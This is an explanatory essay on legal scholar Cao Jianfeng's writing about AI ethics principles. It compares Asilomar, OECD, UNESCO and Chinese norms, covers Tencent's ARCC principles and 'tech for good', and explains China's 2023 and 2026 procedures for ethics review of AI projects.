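# Cao Jianfeng's writing on AI ethics principles and "tech for good" (科技向善)

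## Cao Jianfeng and the ethics principles he writes about

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰), also known in English as Jeff Cao, is a Chinese legal scholar who writes about the law and ethics of artificial intelligence. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*, he earned his doctorate in law at the University of International Business and Economics, was a research fellow at Tencent Research Institute from 2015 to 2026, and is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University Law School.

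Tencent Research Institute is the in-house think tank of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat. It studies law and policy and also presents the company to outsiders. Its 2020 slide deck, *Tencent AI and ethics*, covers Tencent's laboratories and AI products along with its ethics. An article that Cao signed is therefore better evidence of his views than an institute publication.

He is also a member of the AI ethics and governance committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a seat he already held while at Tencent, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao*. He is vice-chair of a similar committee at the Shenzhen Association for Artificial Intelligence and an expert member of the World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance.

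An early statement by Cao in English appeared in July 2018 in *China May Become the World's Leader in AI. But at What Cost?*, a group discussion in the online magazine ChinaFile (2018), which covers China. The closing comment appears to be his. Its writer expects an "algorithmic society", worries that algorithms are hard to understand, and concludes that AI needs legal and ethical rules, which European countries had already begun to draw up. The writer also counts China's "relatively loose Internet regulation" among its advantages over the United States. Other participants wrote at length about police surveillance, which the closing comment does not discuss.

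### Principles and soft law

An ethics principle is a general statement of what people who build or use a technology should aim for or avoid, such as "treat people fairly" or "be able to explain a decision." Principles leave much open, such as how much explanation is enough and who judges. Most AI principles are soft law. Like other norms and guidelines of this kind, they set expectations but carry no legal penalty of their own.

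China's privacy rules illustrate the difference between ethics principles and binding law. Under the country's 2021 Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence (the Ethical Norms), developers should respect people's right to know about, and consent to, the use of their data. The Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, covers many of the same issues, but it lets regulators fine a company up to 5% of its previous year's turnover for a grave violation. A company that ignores the Ethical Norms faces no legal penalty unless the same conduct also breaks a statute.

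In *论软法的实施机制* ("On the implementation mechanisms of soft law"), Shen Kui (沈岿, 2024), a law professor at Peking University, argues that soft law gets its force from persuasion. He distinguishes whether people ought to follow a norm from whether they do, and finds that AI ethics norms suffer from an "effectiveness deficit" (实效赤字) in practice. Compliance is voluntary, the wording is abstract, and the documents are scattered and overlap. Companies have little motive to obey, and there is a fatalistic sense in the field that the development of AI will override any restraint.

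Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024), in *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* ("Improving the soft-law governance of AI"), make a similar diagnosis and add that nobody supervises how soft law is carried out. Neither article concludes that soft law is useless. Authorities can write it quickly and change it easily, which suits a technology whose risks are hard to predict, and Shen points out that it can apply across borders. Zeng and colleagues want binding law to back it, while Shen looks to indirect means such as organisational bodies, technical methods, benchmarks, and outside pressure and incentives. Since soft law carries no penalty, it is worth asking what else might make someone follow each document.

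### Four documents

The oldest of the four is the *Asilomar AI Principles*, which came out of a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held the conference. There are 23 principles in three groups: five on research, thirteen on ethics and values, and five on longer-term issues. The first is that the goal of research should be to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Under later principles, systems should be safe throughout their working life, it should be possible to find out why a system caused harm, and systems that improve or copy themselves should be strictly controlled. The principles were aimed mainly at AI researchers, although some, such as avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons, depend mostly on governments. Anyone could sign, and there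 is no penalty for signatories who later act against the principles.

The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the attendees supported it. Jack Stilgoe and Andrew Maynard, who both study how societies govern new technology, soon criticised this process, calling in the Guardian in February 2017 for "messy, democratic discussions" about AI. The objection has more force against some principles than others. A near-unanimous vote of researchers is decent evidence of the research culture they would accept, but very poor evidence on other subjects the Asilomar list covers, such as how the public wants the wealth from AI shared or which human values a machine ought to serve.

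Governments wrote the second document, the Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted it in May 2019 and revised it in May 2024. Its five principles for "AI actors", the organisations and people that develop, deploy or operate AI, cover inclusive growth and well-being; human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. It also makes five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and workers' skills. The 2024 revision added wording on misuse and misinformation.

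The European Union published its guidelines a month before the OECD. Gasparotti (2019), in *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence*, found no major difference between the two texts, except that the EU's was clearer and more detailed. Both aim at trustworthy AI, meaning AI that people have grounds to rely on because it is safe, fair, explainable and accountable. Gasparotti also records that the G20 leaders endorsed the OECD guidelines. China is not an OECD member but belongs to the G20, so its government has endorsed principles drawn from the OECD text. A government that neglects them cannot be taken to court or fined for it. The OECD reviews how its recommendations are being carried out, and the pressure to follow them comes from other governments that read the results.

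UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021) is much broader. All 193 states that then belonged to the United Nations' education, science and culture agency adopted it that November, including China. The United States was not a member at the time. The text is addressed mainly to states, though UNESCO also offers it as guidance to companies and researchers. It sets out four values and ten principles and, unusually for such a document, lists specific actions in eleven policy areas, including data, education, labour and health. One of those actions is an ethical impact assessment, in which a government or company works out, before deploying a system, whom it might harm.

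As for enforcement, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said in the adoption announcement, *教科文组织会员国通过首份人工智能伦理全球协议*, that states are responsible for applying the text and that UNESCO would ask them to report regularly on their progress. Each state writes its own report, even if it has done little to apply the text.

The last of the four is China's Ethical Norms, which the National Governance Specialist Committee for New Generation Artificial Intelligence issued on 25 September 2021. The Ministry of Science and Technology published them the next day in *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021). They apply to any person, company or institution involved in AI, and they cover four kinds of activity: management (strategy, policy, regulation and oversight), research and development (science and product design), supply (production, operation and sales), and use (buying, consuming and operating).

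Six basic requirements hold for everyone:

- enhance human well-being
- promote fairness and justice
- protect privacy and security
- keep AI controllable and trustworthy
- strengthen responsibility
- improve ethical literacy

Another 18 requirements apply to the four activities and are fairly practical. Developers should improve the quality of their data and check it for bias. Suppliers should tell users clearly when a product relies on AI and give them an easy way to opt out of it. Some clauses prohibit conduct, such as using AI to endanger national security, but the Ethical Norms set no penalties for violating them. The committee is responsible for interpreting the text, and it invites companies, universities and associations to write more detailed norms of their own. Later Chinese rules set up a procedure for some of these requirements through ethics review, in which a committee assesses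 projects and can refuse them.

### Four versions of human control

All four documents address human control over AI, and on a quick reading they agree. The Asilomar principles state that "Humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". In 2019 the OECD listed a "capacity for human determination" among its expected safeguards, and in 2024 it replaced this with "human agency and oversight". UNESCO's text states that "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The Ethical Norms require AI to be "always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下).

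These demands differ. The Asilomar principle concerns who chooses to delegate, and sets no limit on what they may delegate. The OECD treats human oversight as one of several safeguards, to be fitted to the context. Its principle is therefore the weakest requirement of the four, though probably the easiest for an engineer to apply, since a spam filter and a surgical robot need not meet the same standard. The OECD does add that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm. Only UNESCO names a class of decisions that should generally stay with people. It also accepts that people may cede control in limited contexts, provided a person or legal entity remains responsible.

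The Chinese formula is the most absolute, and the clauses around it are the most specific. The Ethical Norms give people the right to decline an AI service, to leave an interaction with an AI system at any time, and to halt the system's operation at any time. The first two rights are easy to picture in a consumer app, but the third is harder. A hospital patient can hardly have the right to switch off a system that other patients depend on, and the Ethical Norms do not specify who may halt a system. Chinese law is binding but narrower. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, a person can refuse a decision that significantly affects their rights if a company made it by automated means alone.

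### What Cao finds missing

Cao addresses principles most directly under his own name in "From Principle to Practice: Value Alignment in AI Ethics and Governance", an article in the *German Law Journal*. Shenzhen University Law School's *成果推介* (2026), a notice of new publications by its staff, carries the abstract. Cao defines value alignment as the process of making sure that AI systems act in accordance with human values, norms and ethical principles. He argues that China should make it a "strategic pillar" of its AI governance.

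Cao starts from the view that China already has a comprehensive set of laws, ethical norms and self-regulatory measures. His title suggests that he sees the shortfall in putting written principles into practice. The Ethical Norms are instructions to people, so a developer can agree with every line, write a compliance document, and still train a model that behaves badly. Alignment, by contrast, is a property of the model, and people can test for it, at least in part, by observing what the model does.

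The idea also appears in the oldest of the four documents, the Asilomar principles. The tenth principle calls for designing highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour align with human values. The Ethical Norms include a similar requirement, controllability, but it doesn't guarantee alignment. An operator may be able to stop a system that has pursued nothing worthwhile up to that point.

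Cao does not appear to assess the four documents one by one, or to argue that Chinese and international principles are converging, in any openly accessible signed text. If he does so anywhere, it is most likely in a 2019 article on AI ethics and governance in the EU, credited to him and Fang Lingman (方龄曼). If the 2018 ChinaFile comment is his, he at least treats Europe there as having started a task that China also needed to take up.

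But his argument depends on whether the Chinese and international documents mean the same things by the same words, because somebody has to specify human values before a system can be aligned with them. If the meanings match, an engineer in Shenzhen and one in Paris can work from roughly the same specification. Otherwise the engineer, or the engineer's government, still has to choose which values "human values" refers to.

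### Whether the principles converge

There is a strong case for convergence. The vocabulary overlaps heavily, and China has endorsed the G20's version of the OECD principles as well as UNESCO's text. Influence has also run in both directions. According to *联合国教科文组织《人工智能伦理问题建议书》的借鉴启示及其中国贡献*, a Chinese study of the UNESCO recommendation from a human rights perspective, China's part in the drafting helped the ideas of "peaceful, just and interconnected societies" and sustainability win wide acceptance among member states.

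In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2022), Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne compare the EU expert group's principles with those the Chinese committee issued in 2019, two years before it wrote the Ethical Norms. They argue that principles that look alike can differ in meaning because they come from different philosophical traditions and serve different goals. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues compare Chinese and EU strategies in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union* (2021). They describe China's approach as centred on innovation, with a later emphasis on "common prosperity", and the EU's as centred on protecting fundamental rights.

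Some critics are blunter. On *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*, a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, which also convened Asilomar, one speaker welcomed the commitments in Chinese AI principles but called them "very abstract statements". The speaker found some of them starkly at odds with censorship, surveillance and the racially targeted use of facial recognition in Xinjiang. This charge is serious, but it differs from Fung and Etienne's. A government that breaks a principle may still understand it as everyone else does, so showing that the meaning differs requires looking at the wording.

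Both sides can find support in the wording of the Ethical Norms. The first basic requirement is to follow the common values of humankind and respect human rights, which is wording UNESCO might use. The same requirement also calls for complying with national or regional ethics and putting the public interest first, but it includes no guidance for when these conflict. Another participant in the 2018 ChinaFile discussion had seen the same problem in an earlier Chinese white paper, which stated that AI should be consistent with the interests and morals of most humans. The participant expected that in China those interests would "likely be equated with those of the ruling Communist Party".

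The Ethical Norms do address officials. Those who manage AI should stay within defined powers, respect people's privacy, freedom and dignity, and avoid using power improperly, though other rules determine what counts as improper. UNESCO's text specifically rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, a provision the Ethical Norms lack.

The case for convergence is strong where the documents deal with what a company owes its users, such as notice, consent, fair treatment and a way to opt out, but much weaker where they deal with what a state may do to its citizens. In an example from the ChinaFile discussion, police in Shenzhen displayed the faces of jaywalkers on large screens at intersections. An officer could presumably turn such a system off at any time, which would satisfy the demand that AI stay under human control. The Ethical Norms and the UNESCO recommendation use almost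 the same words about human dignity, but a Chinese police department and a European court could well disagree about whether the system respects it.

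## Tencent's four principles and the idea of tech for good

Cao worked for about eleven years at an institute that had its own terms for AI ethics. One was tech for good (科技向善), the idea that people should develop and use technology for good ends. Another was ARCC, the four principles that AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable.

Ma Huateng (马化腾), the Tencent chief executive better known abroad as Pony Ma, proposed the four principles in 2018. According to the Tencent Research Institute's page on the subject, Jason Si (司晓), the head of the institute, translated and elaborated them as ARCC. The acronym sounds like "ark", and Si compared the principles to Noah's ark, describing an "ethical ark" that would protect the healthy development of AI. The page does not mention Cao, who originated neither the four principles nor the idea of tech for good.

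### From research project to company mission

Tech for good began as a research project. CUHK Law's *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a biography of Si, credits him with starting it, and the institute's English page, *Tech for Good*, dates it to 2017. According to the page, companies should release the potential of new technology to benefit most people and take responsibility in their products for preventing misuse. The institute surveyed users, held an annual forum and gave an award. Tony Zhang (张志东), Tencent's former chief technology officer, called tech for good a "product ability", which makes it the responsibility of product designers as well as those who run the company's charities.

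Zhou Yu (周余), an editor at the Chinese site Huxiu, wrote a sceptical history of the slogan in July 2019, available in English in Jordan Schneider's *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy*. Zhou reports that Tencent first used the slogan internally in 2017 and that Zhang used it publicly at an institute event in January 2018. Ma then wrote about it for a special issue of The Economist, but described it only as charity. The institute and several executives came to use it to mean something closer to self-examination, with technology companies fixing problems they have helped cause, such as information overload, online rumours and higher prices for loyal customers.

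In March 2019, Ma submitted a proposal on technology ethics and tech for good to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, where he was a deputy. As Chen Chao of the news site Huanqiu reported in *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (2019), Ma wanted the state to write ethical guidelines for new technologies, and regulators to draft industry guidelines together with companies, academic groups and the public. He also wanted support for self-regulation, including ethics review, and a common global framework for AI ethics. The rest of the proposal, on law and education, called for rules on collecting and using data, safety standards for AI, action against new kinds of crime, and digital skills teaching for the whole population.

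On 4 May 2019 Ma posted a note on WeChat about Tencent's new "vision and mission". Zhou counts this as the official announcement and as Ma's first endorsement of the institute's work. But two days later, at a summit on China's digital development, Ma still said he hoped tech for good would become the company's vision and mission. Zhou found the old mission still on Tencent's website that July, and judged the institute to be "relatively far from the center" of the company. Tech for good did become part of the mission in 2019, but the slow adoption is a reason not to treat the institute's early publications as company policy.

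### What ARCC demands

Si argued for the four principles in an article for the World Economic Forum, *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). The technology news site TechNode ran a version under Si's name, with a note that the opinions were his own. One of his examples is Miying, a Tencent system that screens medical images for signs of cancer. At the time, radiologists in hundreds of hospitals were working with it. It had analyzed billions of images and referred hundreds of thousands of high-risk cases to specialists. Si uses Miying to illustrate availability, but it is a useful test of all four principles.

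An available system should reach as many people as possible, including the elderly, disabled people and those in developing areas. In theory, Miying does this by helping hospitals that cannot hire enough radiologists with their scans. The principle also covers fairness. Data should be accurate, current, complete and representative, and developers should find and remove bias while they build the system. Si calls this ethics by design, modelled on privacy by design, in which engineers build in data protection from the start. For Miying, that would mean checking whether the scans it learned from resemble those of the patients it now screens. If most of them came from large city hospitals, the system could do worse in the places that wide access should help.

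Reliability covers resistance to cyberattacks, rigorous testing, and privacy. Si's example of testing is Tencent's self-driving cars, which covered more than a thousand kilometres on a closed site before the company obtained a licence to test them on public roads in Shenzhen. This is weak evidence of safety, because most human drivers also get through a thousand kilometres without a serious crash. Miying's numbers are much bigger, but the number of cases it picked out does not show how many turned out to be cancer or how many cancers it missed, and a hospital would need to know both.

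Neural networks are hard to make comprehensible because even their developers often cannot trace how they reach a result. ARCC therefore calls for explaining decisions rather than fully disclosing algorithms, with the level of detail depending on the audience. Si argues that regulators need deep technical knowledge, while users need plain information about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. He says companies "should be required" to provide this information. The institute also says on its page that people should be able to challenge decisions and that victims of harm should get relief.

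Miying has some documentation of this kind. The World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report from an international body based in Beijing, describes the manual for Miying's software for assessing pneumonia from CT scans. The manual specifies who is qualified to use the software, explains how it works, and breaks down the sources, quantity and distribution of the training and test data. A doctor or an auditor could use that breakdown to look for bias, but it would be much less useful to a patient, who is the person most likely to want to challenge a result.

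Under the last principle, humans should always be in charge, a system's benefits should substantially outweigh its risks, and people should define where AI may be applied. Under ARCC, people should also take precautions so that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, serves humanity if it appears. Si thinks fear of extinction should not stop people from pursuing new technology, but he wants safeguards against foreseeable risks.

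With Miying, specialists examine the high-risk cases. Si praises the system for freeing doctors from the daily labour of looking at pictures, which presumably means they spend less time on the scans it marks as low-risk. If so, doctors have good control over false alarms but much less over missed cancers, which are usually the worse mistake. ARCC requires a boundary but doesn't specify where it lies, so it does not settle whether a hospital may leave the low-risk scans to the machine.

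### The 2020 revision and the ladder of rules

The Tencent Research Institute restated the principles in its April 2020 slide deck. One change was to the principle of reliability. The web page and Si's article both call for digital, physical and political security, but the slides replaced "political" with "social". The institute gave no reason in the slides. It may have wanted a milder word for their audience, an international open-source foundation, although Si had used "political" for the World Economic Forum's international readers a year earlier.

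The new word may not be much of a concession either. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, interprets "societal security" in the Chinese government's 2019 AI principles as implying that collective well-being, as the Communist Party defines it, comes before individual freedoms. Tencent's slides are a different document, but a Chinese company would know the official usage.

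Other edits affect what a developer has to do. The slides add that humans take responsibility for AI. They clarify that an explanation need not include the complete algorithm or every step it took, and they add data privacy and safety as grounds for limiting transparency. Those grounds are reasonable, since publishing a medical model's training data could expose patients, but they also give a company more reasons to refuse a request for information. ARCC provides no one to judge whether a refusal is fair.

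Ethics by design also broadened, from mainly a way to deal with bias on the web page to the route to "value-aligned" AI in the slides. In the slides it covers users' digital well-being, their right to know what an AI system does and what its limits are, and techniques such as federated learning, which lets several organisations train a shared model without pooling their raw data. Hospitals could use federated learning to improve a system like Miying while keeping their scans on their own computers.

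The slides group these ideas under three aims: trust in technology, individual happiness and a sustainable society. ARCC comes under trust, digital well-being and personal development under individual happiness, and tech for good and wide access to AI under a sustainable society. Trust is also Si's main concern in the 2019 article, where he attributes public suspicion of AI to a lack of information. That is only part of the explanation, because a person who knew more about the cases Si himself lists might well trust AI less. They include a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian and a facial recognition app that labelled African Americans as gorillas.

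Si did not expect principles alone to earn that trust, and the institute wrote on its page that "ethics is just the beginning". He proposed a "spectrum of rules" whose lowest level, where he placed ARCC, consists of social conventions, moral rules and self-regulation. Above these come binding standards and regulations, then criminal law for people who use AI maliciously, and finally international law, such as a possible treaty on lethal autonomous weapons.

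The ladder is a sensible answer to anyone who thinks a company wants ethics instead of law, but its order is too simple. Many technical standards are voluntary, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and UNESCO's recommendation is international but still soft law. The ladder also includes no test for when a problem should move up a rung, which is what companies and regulators usually argue about.

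### Trustworthy AI and generative models

ARCC dates from a time when AI systems typically classified or recommended things. Generative models such as ChatGPT, which produce text and images, brought failures that the four principles did not describe. Cao wrote about ChatGPT-type systems in a 2023 article, 迈向可信AI ("Towards trustworthy AI"), which does not appear to be openly accessible. He is also credited as a contributor to one other text from about that time and as co-author of another.

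The World Internet Conference report lists Cao as one of three contributors from Tencent. More than 40 organisations took part, including Alibaba, Huawei, IBM and Intel, and a Chinese government think tank edited the text, so no single passage is evidence of Cao's opinion. The report shows how the older idea of trustworthy AI was extended to generative models, with safety now including the accuracy of what a model writes. It cites a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ChatGPT produced false or misleading claims for 80 of 100 prompts based on known false stories.

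Other demands were new too. People should know when they are dealing with a generative model, and should not depend on it too much. Developers should be able to trace its results, and should align it with human values through filtering, watermarks and adversarial testing. The report also notes that a product built on another company's large model can inherit that model's faults. ARCC assumes that a company can examine its own system, which is much harder when another company trained the model and kept the data.

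Cao and Si co-wrote a short, mostly technical essay on value alignment in large models for *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI*, a collection from the World Federation of Engineering Organizations (WFEO). A disclaimer describes the views as their personal opinions.

The central method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train an initial model, ask people to judge its answers, and turn those judgements into a reward signal. They then adjust the model to produce more answers that score well, and repeat the process. Cao and Si credit the method with reducing bias and harmful output. They also say that it is hard to scale up, that it reflects the preferences of the people who judge the answers, and that it may not keep a model aligned in the long term. They report growing interest in using AI models to help human judges or replace them.

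This would ease the shortage of human judges but would not solve the problem of their preferences. An AI judge's standards are also learned, and a company that uses one still has to decide whose standards those should be. The essay does not discuss this. It recommends checking training data for bias and gaps in representation, building models that people can interpret, and red teaming, in which testers put dangerous or probing questions to a model to find its faults. These are ARCC's requirements for fairness, explanation and testing, put in a form that engineers could use. The essay also presents alignment as essential for future superintelligent AI, whereas ARCC had one line on precaution.

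Tencent's institutional work moved the same way. In January 2024 the company published a report on the safety and ethics of large models. *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI, names the co-authors as a Tsinghua University school, a Zhejiang University laboratory, Tencent's Hunyuan model and its Zhuque security lab. In a later issue, *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding noted that the Tencent report had highlighted a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, an international software security group. ARCC covered protection against cyberattacks only in general terms, whereas a security team can check a model for each weakness on the list.

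Tencent Research Institute added a commercial argument that July. Its report on trends in large models, *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024), which Cao probably helped write, calls human-machine alignment an important competitive strength for a product. If that is right, a company can benefit commercially from behaving responsibly.

### Tencent's current principles

Tencent now publishes five Responsible AI Principles for the company as a whole:

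- AI should always serve humanity, in line with the tech for good mission.
- Tencent manages risks to privacy, data security and algorithmic fairness, and works to prevent misuse.
- It identifies and responds to hazards during development, deployment and operation, and sets "safety red lines".
- It tells users what its AI can and cannot do, with explanations or labels.
- It contributes to technical standards and works with others on responsible deployment.

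ARCC describes what AI should be like, while most of the newer text describes what Tencent does. The third principle, for example, begins "We have established". This is an improvement in one respect, because an outsider could in theory check whether a mechanism exists and works. The newer principles also cover systems already in use, which matters because a generative model's faults often emerge only after millions of people have tried it. But the text does not specify the red lines, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether Tencent has crossed one.

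The current principles leave out ARCC's right to challenge a decision, its promise of relief for people harmed by AI, and any mention of AGI. Tencent now promises to explain what a system can do, which is less than ARCC's promise to explain the system's decisions. A patient whose scan Miying had misread could cite ARCC in a complaint to Tencent, but the current principles would help less, except perhaps for the promise to handle safety hazards effectively.

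### Reputation, incentives and the state

MERICS called ARCC the most detailed set of AI principles that any Chinese company had produced by 2021, but doubted that such documents changed much. It found that most Chinese companies' principles lacked concrete measures to carry them out, that companies were reluctant to pay for slow and expensive safeguards, and that the declarations might serve only to improve their reputations. MERICS thought the government made the problem worse by both supporting AI companies and buying from them, since a company could publish principles on fairness and also sell facial recognition to the police.

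Critics have made the charge against tech for good in particular. Zhou saw a strong element of government relations in it from the start. Schneider linked Ma's interest to the government's freeze on approvals to monetize games, which had hurt Tencent's profits in 2018, and thought the company was trying to appease the government more than the public. The institute started the project in 2017, before the freeze, so the freeze cannot explain where the idea came from, but it may well explain why Ma took it up from a research institute with little standing in the company.

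Tencent's executives have replied, mostly by explaining their motives. Seng Yee Lau, a senior vice-president, told the Financial Times that tech for good came from the idea that human goodness comes from within and does not depend on government enforcement. WARC, a marketing news service, reported that Lau also said in the interview that users had entrusted Tencent with sensitive information and that "we must uphold our integrity above the requirements of the law". Ma made a similar point in Tencent's social value report for 2024. Huanqiu's *AI向善成为内在驱动力 腾讯发布2024年度可持续社会价值报告* reports that he describes AI for good as a drive the company has made its own rather than an outside demand, and that he expects AI to win users by creating social value.

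Lau's answer works where the law sets a minimum, because Tencent is free to collect less data than the law allows or explain more than it must. It does not work where the law or the authorities require what critics object to. WARC noted in the same report that Chinese authorities frequently asked WeChat to censor politically sensitive posts, and a company cannot answer critics of that censorship by doing more than the authorities ask. ARCC lists freedom of expression among the rights that AI should respect, but it includes no guidance for a company whose government orders it to remove a post.

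Cao does not answer the objection in any openly accessible text that he signed. The best available reply is the commercial argument in the 2024 trends report, because it does not depend on anyone's good intentions. Customers will notice a chatbot that invents facts, and a hospital can stop buying a system that misses cancers, so Tencent has reason to fix both. Competition gives Tencent much less reason to resist censorship, because its Chinese rivals face the same demands and WeChat's users in China would gain little by switching.

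## Putting principles into practice: ethics review and company committees

Competition only corrects faults that customers notice. A patient whom an algorithm wrongly puts at the back of a queue will probably never find out, so somebody has to look for such faults before a hospital starts using the system. Cao discusses this problem in "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？" ("How to ensure safety when algorithms take part in decisions"), an essay he published in the journal *Qunzhong* (群众) in August 2026, after leaving Tencent. It is his most recent statement on the subject and appears to be the only openly accessible text under his name alone that discusses company ethics committees.

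### Cao's five safeguards

Cao calls algorithms "invisible decision-makers" (隐形决策者). They choose the news people see, filter job applications, affect who gets a loan, and play a part in medical diagnosis and the courts. One faulty algorithm can harm thousands of people, but many algorithms are harmless, so he wants strict rules for high-risk uses and a good deal of freedom for the rest. He proposes five safeguards.

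Cao begins with transparency, because people who don't know why a system treated them as it did can hardly seek a remedy. He says companies should tell people when content comes from AI or when they are dealing with an AI system, and explain particular decisions where necessary, but need not publish source code or trade secrets. He wants graded standards for credit, hiring and medicine, with fuller explanations for decisions that affect people more.

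He then turns to value alignment, which he now describes as an engineering task. An algorithm optimized only for clicks may show people vulgar content and amplify prejudice. He says developers should therefore set alignment requirements for data cleaning, training and safety testing, and "weld" (焊) values such as honesty and fairness into the system rather than patch it after something goes wrong. He calls "people-centred" and "striving for good" (以人为本、向上向善) the Chinese expression of value alignment, which connects the language of tech for good to a technical research field.

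Cao discusses company committees under the third safeguard, early detection of risk. Cao suggests that companies report serious AI incidents and share what they learn, as they already do for industrial accidents and the side effects of drugs. Because algorithms change from day to day and outside regulators cannot keep up, Cao argues that companies should also set up ethics committees, name someone responsible for safety, carry out internal audits and manage risk for as long as a system is in use.

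He writes nothing else about committees, including who should sit on one or whether one could stop a product. He also does not mention ethics review, although ten government departments had issued rules on it for AI only months earlier. Du Yanyong (杜严勇) discusses those rules in the essay that follows Cao's on the same page.

The fourth safeguard is human control. Cao wants people to keep the final say over decisions that affect life, liberty or major interests. For example, a doctor signs the prescription and a judge decides the case. He also writes that algorithms may make decisions as long as people have an opportunity to supervise them, which is a weaker demand. A nurse who can override a computer's ranking of patients, but has only a few seconds to look at each one, meets this weaker demand without having much of a final say.

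Cao's last safeguard is to make developers and providers liable for damage caused by defects in their AI systems. He regards these systems as products and rejects any legal personhood for them. Victims would have to prove a defect and a causal link to their injury, but not that the company was technically at fault. China would need to revise its product liability rules, including the definitions of a product, a producer and a defect. Liability is meant to make unsafe systems expensive, so that companies choose safety out of self-interest.

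This argument relies heavily on liability. Explanations, alignment tests and committees all cost money, and a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to spend it. Liability is a firmer basis than the goodwill that Tencent's executives appealed to, but it depends on victims being able to prove a defect, which is difficult if the company holds the logs and the training data.

### How review works under the 2023 measures

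China's general rules on ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (the 2023 measures), took effect on 1 December 2023 and cover all of science and technology. To see how they work, suppose a company is developing a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency and sends them for treatment in that order, without waiting for a nurse to confirm each ranking.

The company first has to decide whether the project needs review. The measures cover research on animals and on people, including projects that only use people's personal data or biological samples. They also cover other projects that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The triage project needs review for two reasons, because the company trains the system on patients' records and because a wrong ranking could kill someone.

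A company that works in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics committee if its research involves "ethically sensitive fields" (科技伦理敏感领域). The measures do not define this phrase, so the company must first judge for itself whether its research qualifies, though emergency triage would probably count. A company without a committee must commission another organisation's committee in writing.

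The committee needs at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include technical experts and specialists in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and people from outside the company. The company pays for the committee's work and must protect its independence, but the measures set no minimum share of outsiders. Five members make a quorum, and a decision needs two thirds of those present. If four employees and one outsider attend, the employees can approve the triage system over the outsider's objection.

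The project leader then submits an application that includes the research plan, the sources of data and funding, a declaration of conflicts of interest, any consent forms, and a risk assessment with an emergency plan. The committee considers whether the benefits justify the risks, whether the company handles personal data lawfully, and whether the algorithm is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. Here the committee could ask whether the system ranks elderly patients or women with heart attacks too low, and what happens in the emergency room if it crashes.

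The committee normally has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, approve it subject to changes, ask for changes and review it again, or reject it and give reasons. An applicant who disagrees can appeal, but only to the same committee.

For the triage system, approval by the committee is only a preliminary result. Seven kinds of research need a second review by outside experts, and three of them concern AI:

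- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health

The triage system belongs to the last group. The company applies to the provincial authorities or the responsible ministry, which appoint at least five experts, none from the company's committee. The panel checks whether the first review followed the rules and whether its assessment was reasonable. Two thirds of all the experts must agree, normally within 30 days of the application. The company's committee then decides in line with their opinion. The company can skip this step if the state already has to approve the system and makes ethics a condition of approval, which might apply if regulators treat it as a medical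 device.

Once the project has final approval, the company must register it on a national platform within 30 days and report on it every year. The committee reviews the project again at least every six months, compared with every twelve for ordinary projects, and can suspend or end it. Cao's point about speed matters here because the company could retrain its model many times in six months. Developers must promptly report changes that could affect the risk, and two committee members can approve a small change that doesn't alter the balance of risk and benefit. Both rules rely on the developer to recognise when a change matters. The internal audits Cao recommends could catch what the developer misses, if auditors test the model after each update.

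A company that skips review, fakes an approval or goes beyond what the committee approved can face penalties, civil liability or prosecution under other laws, but the measures themselves include no fines. The company is also the first body responsible for investigating its own violations.

### What changed in 2026

The AI-specific rules, *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）* (the 2026 measures), are dated 20 March 2026 and took effect that day. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the announcement on 3 April. In its published explanation, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology cites upholding "tech for good" (科技向善) as one reason for governing AI ethics. Tencent had added the same phrase to its mission seven years earlier, though this does not show that the ministry took it from the company.

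The 2026 measures keep most of the 2023 procedure. Their Chinese text refers back to the 2023 rule, which requires an ethics committee only for work in sensitive fields. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial English translation, summarises the requirement more broadly, as applying to every company that develops AI.

The government's August 2025 draft used a different test. It required organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up committees, according to *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That would have tied the requirement to a company's resources. The final rule ties it to the risk of the company's research, which fits Cao's view that governance should be stricter where risk is higher.

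The main new option for companies without a suitable committee is the service centre. Local authorities and ministries can set up centres that review projects for other organisations, train staff and give advice. A small company building the triage system could send its application to one. Authorities can also ask a centre to carry out the second review, but under the final text, unlike the draft, a centre cannot do both reviews of the same project.

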